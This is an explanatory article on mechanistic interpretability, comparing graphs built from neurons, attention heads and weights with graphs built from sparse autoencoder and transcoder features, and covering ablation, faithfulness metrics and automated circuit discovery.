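# Explaining transformer computation with graphs of neurons, attention signals and weights instead of sparse autoencoder features

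## Transformers as computational graphs

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network computes such scores from its input. They often present their findings as a graph whose nodes are parts of the network and whose edges show which parts influence which others.

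To represent a transformer's computation as a graph, researchers have to decide what the nodes are, how to weight the edges, and how to test the graph against the model. In much recent work, the nodes are features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, has learned from the model's activations. Other researchers use parts the model already has, such as attention heads, single neurons or pieces of weight matrices. Researchers don't yet know which choice gives the better explanation.

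### The parts of a transformer

Each token enters the network as a vector. In Muse Glimmer, an open model that Meta described in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), this vector has 6,656 coordinates. Every layer then adds to it twice, first the output of an attention block and then the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The running sum at a token position is the residual stream:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

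After the last layer, an output matrix turns the stream at the final position into logits.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the consequences of this addition. The stream itself does no processing. Each block reads it through a linear map and adds its output back, so what layer 3 writes can reach layer 30 directly, whatever the layers between them do. Multiplying the matrix that layer 3 writes through by the matrix that layer 30 reads through gives the "virtual weights" between the two layers. Each logit is also a sum with one term per component. If a head's output adds 1.5 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.2 to the logit of "John", the head directly contributes 1.3 to the difference between them. However, transformers rescale the stream before each block reads it, by a factor that depends on the whole stream. Analysts usually treat this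 factor as constant for a given input.

Attention heads are the parts that move information between token positions. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", from a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. The right continuation is "Mary". A head working at the last position multiplies the stream there by a query matrix W_Q, and the stream at each position up to that point by a key matrix W_K. The dot product of the query with a key is the score for that position, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O meanwhile fix what the head would write if all its weight fell on a given position. With xⱼ for the stream at position j and d for the head's internal dimension (128 in Muse Glimmer),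 the output at position i is

head output = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ W_V W_O, where aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (xᵢ W_Q) · (xⱼ W_K) / √d

An attention head's query and key matrices determine where it takes information from, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. In the store sentence, Wang and colleagues found late heads, which they called name mover heads, that put most of their attention on "Mary" and write a vector that raises the logit of "Mary".

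How an attention head computes its attention weights can be studied separately from how it uses them. Elhage and colleagues suggest running the model once, recording the attention weights aᵢⱼ, and holding them fixed, which makes each head a linear function of the residual stream. Many later methods do the same, which leaves the attention weights themselves unexplained.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. In the older design, an input matrix maps the stream to a longer vector, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, and an output matrix maps the result back to the size of the stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the longer vector after the nonlinearity, and it reads from one direction in the stream, set by the input matrix. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the layer's output as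 a sum over neurons of each neuron's activation times its row of the output matrix, so each neuron also writes in one direction.

Current models mostly use a gated version, which Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Here a neuron reads two directions, w and v:

activation = Swish(x · w) × (x · v), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Swish is near zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The first factor therefore works roughly as a switch, while the second sets the size and sign of the product. A gated neuron can push the stream either way along its output direction, while a neuron with the simpler ReLU function (zero for negative inputs, the input itself otherwise) can push it only one way. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted the gated design (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). Some models also divide each MLP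 layer into many small "experts". In Solar Open, a model from the Korean company Upstage, a router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts plus one that all tokens share (*Solar Open Technical Report*, 2026), so most of a layer's neurons do nothing on any given token.

Each of Muse Glimmer's 52 layers has 32 attention heads and 19,968 neurons. In total, the model has 1,664 heads and 1,038,336 neurons, or 156 neurons for every coordinate of the residual stream.

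### Nodes, edges and circuits

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a computational graph, in which nodes are terms of the computation (heads, neurons, embeddings) and edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit for naming the right person in sentences like the one about the store contains 26 heads. The unit of a graph is the kind of component used as a node, and the same component at two token positions often counts as two nodes.

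Each block's input is the sum of all earlier components' outputs, so the full graph has an edge from each component to every later one. The number of edges is manageable when the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, but using Muse Glimmer's neurons as nodes gives about half a trillion edges at a single token position, so any readable graph has to omit nearly all of them.

To decide which edges to keep, researchers need a weight for each one. One way to measure an edge's effect is to recompute a single later component as if one earlier component had produced a different output, leave that earlier output unchanged for everything else, and record how the logits change. This requires running the model once per edge, so people often estimate the effect from gradients instead. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this covers all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass.

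The other option is to compute how much the earlier node adds to the later node's input on one particular prompt. A graph with such weights is an attribution graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built theirs from transcoder features, with further nodes for the input tokens, for the output logits and for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They hold the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed, which makes the influence of one feature on the next linear, and then set

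edge weight = activation of the source × virtual weight from source to target

If the source has activation 3 and the virtual weight is 0.4, the edge has a value of 1.2. The values of a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input before the nonlinearity. If the same source is inactive on another prompt, the edge has a value of 0, although the virtual weight is the same.

An attribution graph therefore describes one input, whereas a circuit in the sense of Wang and colleagues describes a task, meaning a whole distribution of inputs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much of a single input's circuit a task circuit covers. For each of 1,000 inputs per task, on six tasks and five models, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. They then formed a task circuit from the nodes that recurred in at least half of the inputs. The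 median coverage was 88.6% when the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were neurons. Coverage was far lower for neurons at every cut-off from 1% to 30%. Ablating the few recurring neurons still hurt performance on most tasks, but a neuron graph for a task leaves out most of the neurons that scored highly on any one input.

### Removing parts of the model

Researchers test a graph by overwriting a node's value during the computation and observing how the output changes, which is called ablating the node. The result depends on the replacement value.

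Zero ablation sets a node's value to zero. This is simple, but zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may rely on the node's usual value as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces a node's value with its average over a set of inputs. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set matters a lot. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, such as Anna, Tom and Lucy in place of Mary, John and John. The average keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain slot, but not which name it was or that one name occurred twice. An average over the original sentences would have kept the information about the repetition, which helps to solve the task.

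A third method, called activation patching or resample ablation, takes the value from a contrasting input. If the prompt is "The parents" and the question is whether "is" or "are" follows, the value could come from "The parent". The model really produces this value, whereas an average of many vectors may resemble none of them. But the swap only reveals parts whose values differ between the two inputs. Gao and colleagues' *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example from a Python task where both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping doesn't change the name that some parts copy to the final token, so those parts look irrelevant. Mean ablation detects them because the name varies from pair to pair.

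### Faithfulness and completeness

The usual scores need a number m for how strongly the model exhibits the behaviour. Most often m is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged over many such sentences. Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit, M∖C for everything outside the circuit, and ∅ for the empty circuit, with every node ablated. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and later Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use

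faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the score when only the circuit runs normally, and m(M∖C) is the score when the circuit is the part that the researcher ablates. Under mean ablation, m(∅) represents what the model does with general information about the task and none about the particular sentence. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so the second name is a little misleading: a low value means that the circuit is complete. With invented numbers:

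| What runs normally | Average logit difference | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 4.0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the circuit | 3.3 | (3.3 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.8 (faithfulness) |
| Everything except the circuit | 1.9 | (1.9 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.4 (completeness) |

The circuit alone recovers 80% of the behaviour, yet 40% remains without it. These results are compatible because a network can contain redundant components. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup name mover heads, which take over the copying only when an experimenter disables the regular ones. A circuit that omits the backups could look very faithful and still score badly on completeness.

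Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that lower the logit of the correct name. A circuit that omits them may reach a logit difference of 4.7, for a score of 1.2, which is as far from the model's behaviour as a score of 0.8.

Only the first of the four numbers in the table does not depend on the ablation method. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 26-head circuit scored 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 when activations were replaced with values from contrasting sentences. A circuit found in the same model by an automated method went from 1.486 to 1.002. Faithfulness scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same ablation method. The scores are also averages, so they can hide large errors on individual inputs, which stricter tests look for.

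### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

Neurons seem like natural units because an MLP's nonlinearity acts on each coordinate of its hidden vector separately. The residual stream has no such special coordinates. One could rotate it, counter-rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and have the same model in different coordinates. This doesn't work for the hidden vector, because the nonlinearity does not commute with the rotation. There is therefore some reason to expect training to align concepts with neurons, but in language models it often doesn't, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

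The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress several features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when the features were often active together, but stored all five when each was rarely active.

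For example, two neurons can represent five concepts as arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart, with each axis standing for one neuron. The first arrow lies along the first axis, and its two neighbours each have a component of 0.31 along that axis, so the first neuron responds fully to one concept and weakly to two others. To recover the concepts, each one gets a reading, which is the dot product of the current vector with that concept's arrow, minus 0.31, with negative results set to zero. If only the first concept is present, it reads 0.69 and the others read zero. If the first and third are present together, their arrows add up to a short vector along the second, so both of them read zero and the second, which is absent, reads 0.31. The scheme is useful only if such collisions are rare, which is why superposition depends on sparse features.

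These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it is unclear how much carries over to real models. A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes. Two concepts could sit at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, so that both neurons respond to both concepts without any superposition. The network could also encode concepts nonlinearly, or use a compositional code without separate features. The cause matters for the choice of units, because rotating the axes would fix the 45-degree case and a sparse autoencoder's larger dictionary of directions is a response to superposition, but neither would obviously help with a nonlinear code.

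## Graphs of learned features and the case for other units

If a model stores concepts as overlapping directions, researchers can train a second network to find those directions and use them as the nodes of the graph. The best-known recent graphs are built this way, and researchers who prefer other units mostly argue against this approach.

### How a second network defines a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector d, which is the direction it contributes:

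zᵢ = ReLU(x · eᵢ + bᵢ)

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so most features are zero on any given input. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations (TopK). Nobody specifies in advance what the features mean, so researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active and, if the texts have something in common, give it a label such as "Texas".

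Tracing a computation through an MLP layer is hard with SAEs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate another feature after the MLP. The influence passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so measuring it on one input doesn't show whether Polish surnames always have this effect or whether English surnames would have it too.

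They therefore use a transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, minimising ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² plus the activity penalty. A feature in one transcoder adds z · (d · e′) to the input of a feature in a later one, where e′ is the later feature's encoder vector. The product d · e′ is the virtual weight between the two features, and one can study it without running any text through the model. Replacing d with a token's embedding shows how strongly that token excites the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens that excite it most include "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

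Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of each later layer. If a model strengthens the same concept in five successive layers, a single feature can account for all five.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues build circuits from the features of SAEs for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. They treat these features as if they were part of the model. Each activation equals its SAE reconstruction plus an error, x = x̂ + ε. They include ε as a separate node so that the nodes add up to the model's actual activation.

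To find out which nodes matter, they take pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and a score m, for example the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of giving a node its value from the other input is approximately

(gradient of m with respect to the node) × (value on the other input − value on this input)

They average this over the dataset and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. They select the edges with a similar calculation. The approximation is poor in the earliest layers, so they average the gradient over ten points between the two values.

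On subject-verb agreement, about 100 nodes in the feature graph accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a very small model, and about 500 for most of that of Gemma 2 2B. With neurons as nodes, it took around 1,500 and 50,000, respectively, to account for half of the performance. The comparison has problems, though. Each error node in the feature graph is an entire vector, and deleting the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. The residual stream has no natural coordinates, so we would expect these to make poor units, and the result provides little evidence about neurons in the MLP's hidden layer.

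### Attribution graphs and the Dallas prompt

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues start from a replacement model, in which the cross-layer transcoder's output takes the place of every MLP block's output. For an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. (They had left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.)

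A 50% match isn't good enough to explain a particular answer, so they build a corrected version for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token position, and freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values the original model produced. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way.

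The resulting graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, researchers rescale the weights of each node's incoming edges to shares that sum to 1. They multiply the shares along each path to the output, then add up these products for all the paths from a node to get its influence. They keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They then group features with related meanings by hand into "supernodes".

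In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote saying the name of a capital. These and the Texas features feed into features that promote "Austin". Direct edges from Dallas to Austin also bypass the Texas features.

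They then tested the graph on the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, the model completed the prompt with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some of the effects on other features follow automatically from how they intervened, so they relied most on changes in the model's output.

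The two-step account doesn't seem specific to one model or one kind of unit. *ADAG* (2026) notes that Arora and colleagues found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B using neurons as nodes.

The Dallas example is one of the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are selective. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. Even for those prompts, they think they describe a small fraction of what the model does.

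### Errors, splitting and unstable dictionaries

The first argument for other units is that features belong to a second network, so a feature graph is only as good as that network's imitation of the model. The most obvious shortfall is reconstruction error. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. The graph represents this error as error nodes, which have no interpretation and no incoming edges, so nothing can be traced back through them. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

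In one sample graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens and 39% to error nodes. With ordinary one-layer transcoders, only 37% of the influence in a graph of the same prompt traced back to the input tokens. A graph of all the MLP neurons needs no error nodes for the MLP layers, because the neurons' contributions sum exactly to each layer's output. Defenders of learned features can reply that error nodes measure how much is missing, and that the error falls as dictionaries grow.

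However, larger dictionaries make feature splitting and feature absorption worse. In splitting, one feature of a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of what a general feature represents. For example, a feature for words that start with L might not activate on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature already carries that information. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both in a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. To detect splitting, it trained classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from only k features. Adding a second feature improved the results greatly for L but hardly helped for N. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

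Ameisen and colleagues ran into feature splitting too. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The Texas supernode in the Dallas graph also groups several features, including one that responds to Texas law and government, which has little to do with the question. Grouping features into supernodes is the current workaround, but it is laborious and subjective. Different members may also be active on the next prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether the same mechanism is at work. Some researchers are trying to fix this by training SAEs that learn general and specific features together.

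The features an SAE learns also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so a single training run misses features that people could interpret. Features were more consistent across seeds in SAEs with an activity penalty than in TopK SAEs, and in small SAEs than in large ones.

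Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features came back either nearly always or almost never. Deleting the ones that never came back did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. These unstable features often responded to superficial things like fragments of words, and as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in each run.

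*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the instability. Language models represent some concepts, such as temperatures or days of the week, along curves and surfaces, and many equally valid sets of features can cover the same curve. This makes the instability less of a concern when identifying what an activation contains. It is more of a problem for graphs, whose nodes are individual features, because two valid sets of features would still give two different graphs of the same computation.

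### Attention

Because attribution graphs freeze the attention weights, they show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues write that on many prompts this makes their graphs "essentially useless". For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show how the model picked that word out of all the others.

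Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to deal with this. A head's query and key are both linear in the residual stream, so if one writes the streams at the two positions as sums of features and multiplies out, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and errors. The term for feature f at the query position and feature g at the key position is

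z_f · z_g · (d_f W_Q) · (d_g W_K)

With activations of 2 and 3 and a dot product of 0.5, this pair would add 3 to the score. They also record how much each head contributed to each edge between positions, to identify which heads need explaining.

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads responsible attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features in these heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. They also found heads that detect whether two things fit together, such as "banana" and "yellow". For the question of whether bananas are yellow, replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries was enough to change the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

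This answers the objection that feature graphs can't explain attention, but it has drawbacks. The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, but lost the linear interactions through MLPs that were the reason for using transcoders. Their method explains attention scores rather than the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores at other positions. Error nodes also still obscure part of the computation. On a multiple-choice question, the researchers could show that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but not how the model had computed that feature.

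### Training cost

Unlike a neuron graph, a graph of learned features requires first training a new dictionary for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours.

This objection seems the weakest, at least for models of that size, because the cost comes only once per model and any number of people can then use the result. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, public software now supports attribution graphs for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and these re-implementations have reproduced many of the original findings.

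### Different mechanisms with the same output

A more serious worry is that a transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately while computing it in a different way. A gated neuron multiplies two projections of the residual stream, whereas a standard transcoder feature applies a threshold to one, so approximating a single neuron takes several features.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows that the problem can arise even when the forms match. The model computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds exactly this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with ones in the first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects this input and outputs the whole answer, although the model has no such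 mechanism. It did so because one active feature adds less to the sparsity penalty than three. Training the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs removed the extra feature, though Olah calls the note very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a model with superposition.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small Boolean network whose true circuit is known. The sparsity penalty helps explain why. Ameisen and colleagues base it on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors. Concatenating four vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length only 2, so one early feature that writes to four layers incurs a smaller penalty than four features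 that each write to one.

In the Dallas graph, this kind of error would produce edges directly from Dallas to Austin. The Sacramento experiment is good evidence that the route through Texas exists in Haiku. It is less clear whether the direct edges reflect a shortcut in Haiku or one that the transcoder introduced.

It is unclear how often this happens in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in their graphs and the effect of ablating the first feature in the model. They also applied the same disturbances to the corrected replacement model and the original. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

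*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested SAEs and transcoders on a model whose true features are known. Transcoders recovered those features better, with an average cosine similarity to the true output directions of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for SAEs. This supports using transcoders for circuits. But the transcoder's match was imperfect even though its reconstruction error was only 1%, so a very low error doesn't guarantee the right features.

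### Are features easier to understand?

The strongest argument for features is that people can make sense of them. In the study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated SAE features significantly more interpretable than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues measured interpretability with two automatic scores based on a language model's judgements. Cross-layer transcoders scored better than one-layer transcoders on each measure, and both kinds of transcoder scored substantially better than neurons, even after the researchers set weak neuron activations to zero to make the neurons easier to interpret.

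Transcoder features seem at least as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found higher automatic interpretability scores for transcoders at the same reconstruction error.

These scores rate features one at a time, and a graph of clear nodes can still misdescribe the computation. The two kinds of unit are also less distinct than the scores suggest, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are single neurons "in disguise". Ameisen and colleagues say the rest of their method would work with MLP neurons and still produce useful insights, and Lindsey and colleagues don't expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best abstraction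 in the long run.

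## How a graph is tested, with attention heads and layers as the example

Whole attention heads and MLP layers are the coarsest units in common use. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so researchers can ablate each one and see what changes. Most of today's tests for circuits come from work on graphs like these and also apply to graphs with finer units.

### The indirect-object circuit

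Wang and colleagues found the best-known circuit of this kind, which completes sentences like the earlier one, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call this task indirect object identification. On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues searched for the circuit backwards from the logits. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. Their technique, path patching, measures the effect of an edge as described earlier, taking the head's replacement value from a sentence with three unrelated names. The change can reach the later component directly or through MLP layers, but the heads in between keep their original values.

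The circuit they arrived at works roughly like this:

- At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and output its position. Two other kinds of head get there by a longer route. Previous token heads copy information about "John" onto the next word, "went", and induction heads use it to find "went" from the second "John".
- At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") attend to the second "John" and write this information into the queries of the name mover heads.
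- As a result, the name mover heads attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested individual parts of its explanation. To check that name mover heads copy names in general, the paper computed what each head would output if the head attended entirely to a given name. For name mover heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

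With only the circuit's heads intact, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

### Pruning edges automatically

Finding this circuit by hand took a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and goes through the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node, it tests every incoming edge by replacing the value the edge carries with the value from a contrasting input. It then measures how far the predictions are from the full model's using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

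One test case for ACDC was the "Greater-Than" task, where GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and an earlier manual study had found all 68.

ACDC is sensitive to its settings. On two tiny transformers that implement known programs, it did poorly with contrasting inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly with zero ablation. It also tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference as the score, ACDC didn't recover the heads that lower the logit of the correct name, presumably because deleting them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

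ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tries, which takes a lot of compute. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these passes with the gradient estimate that Marks and colleagues later used for features. Their method, edge attribution patching, scores each edge with this estimate and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

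The estimates are not very accurate. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, they correlated only weakly with the effects measured by patching the edges (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Even so, on average across three tasks, the method matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did.

Overlap with a manually found circuit is a poor test of a graph, though. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, took the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching that included at least 90% of the nodes in the manual indirect-object circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, while the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%. A circuit can contain nearly all the right parts and still fail because one crucial edge is missing. On subject-verb agreement, the likely cause was a missing edge from the input to the first MLP layer. The paper's variant of edge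 attribution patching, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs and has become a standard tool.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) trained a graph neural network to pick out circuit edges and compared it with older methods on InterpBench, a benchmark of models with known circuits. The score was the chance that a method ranked a true edge above a false one. ACDC, the slow method from 2023, still did best, with a median of 0.959, compared with 0.910 for EAP-IG and 0.902 for the graph neural network. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) recorded activations on many inputs, without interventions, and used sparse linear regression to predict each component from earlier ones. This was about as accurate as the gradient methods and needed much less computation, but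 regression picks up statistical dependence, and two components can vary together without either influencing the other.

### Information flow routes

All the patching methods need a contrasting input for each prompt, so people mostly use them on sentences built from templates. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) removed this requirement by redefining a node as the state of the residual stream at one token position, after an attention block or after a whole layer. The edges are the operations that produce one state from others: attention to a position, the MLP layer, and the residual connection that carries the old state forward.

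Each state y is a sum of the vectors that arrive along its edges. The importance of an edge depends on how close its vector z is to that sum:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / total proximity of all the vectors in the sum

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1). Their proximities to that sum are 3 and 1, so their importances are 0.75 and 0.25. For attention edges, the method holds the attention weights fixed and computes a separate vector for each head and position. The algorithm starts from the final state, keeps the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, then does the same at the nodes those edges come from.

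This takes a single forward pass. On 50 indirect-object sentences, Ferrando and Voita needed 5 seconds, while ACDC takes about 8 minutes. Their routes mostly ran through the heads that Wang and colleagues had found, but also included several heads active on nearly every sentence. Those heads were just as active on sentences with three different names, so they dropped out when Ferrando and Voita looked only at the difference between the two kinds of sentence. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares how models process different languages, likewise reports that information flow routes give larger circuits with more generic components than path patching does.

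Ferrando and Voita see this as an advantage, because comparison with a contrasting input hides the components that the model uses for both inputs. On the Greater-Than task, the earlier manual study used years ending in "01" as the contrast. But the model still has to avoid "00" after "01", and the routes included the same heads in both cases. The heads became less important when the contrasting years ended in "00".

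The method measures a component's importance by its share of the residual stream, but a component with a large share may have little effect on the prediction. MLP layers also tend to score higher than attention heads because the method doesn't divide them further.

### Four claims about a circuit

People use circuits to support four different claims:

- The circuit is sufficient. The model still does the task when a researcher ablates everything else.
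- The circuit is necessary. The model fails at the task when a researcher ablates the circuit.
- The circuit is specific. It matters more for this task than for other tasks.
- The circuit describes what happens on each input, and not only on average.

Faithfulness, as defined earlier, tests sufficiency. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same test. Among other things, the studies differed in their replacement values, whether they ablated nodes or edges, and which token positions they ablated.

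These choices affect what the test can show. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. This left all the connections between the 26 heads in place, including any the diagram omits, so the 87% is weak evidence that the edges are right. In some other studies, researchers run the model on a contrasting sentence and restore only the circuit's original values. Miller and colleagues point out that information from the original sentence can then pass through edges outside the circuit.

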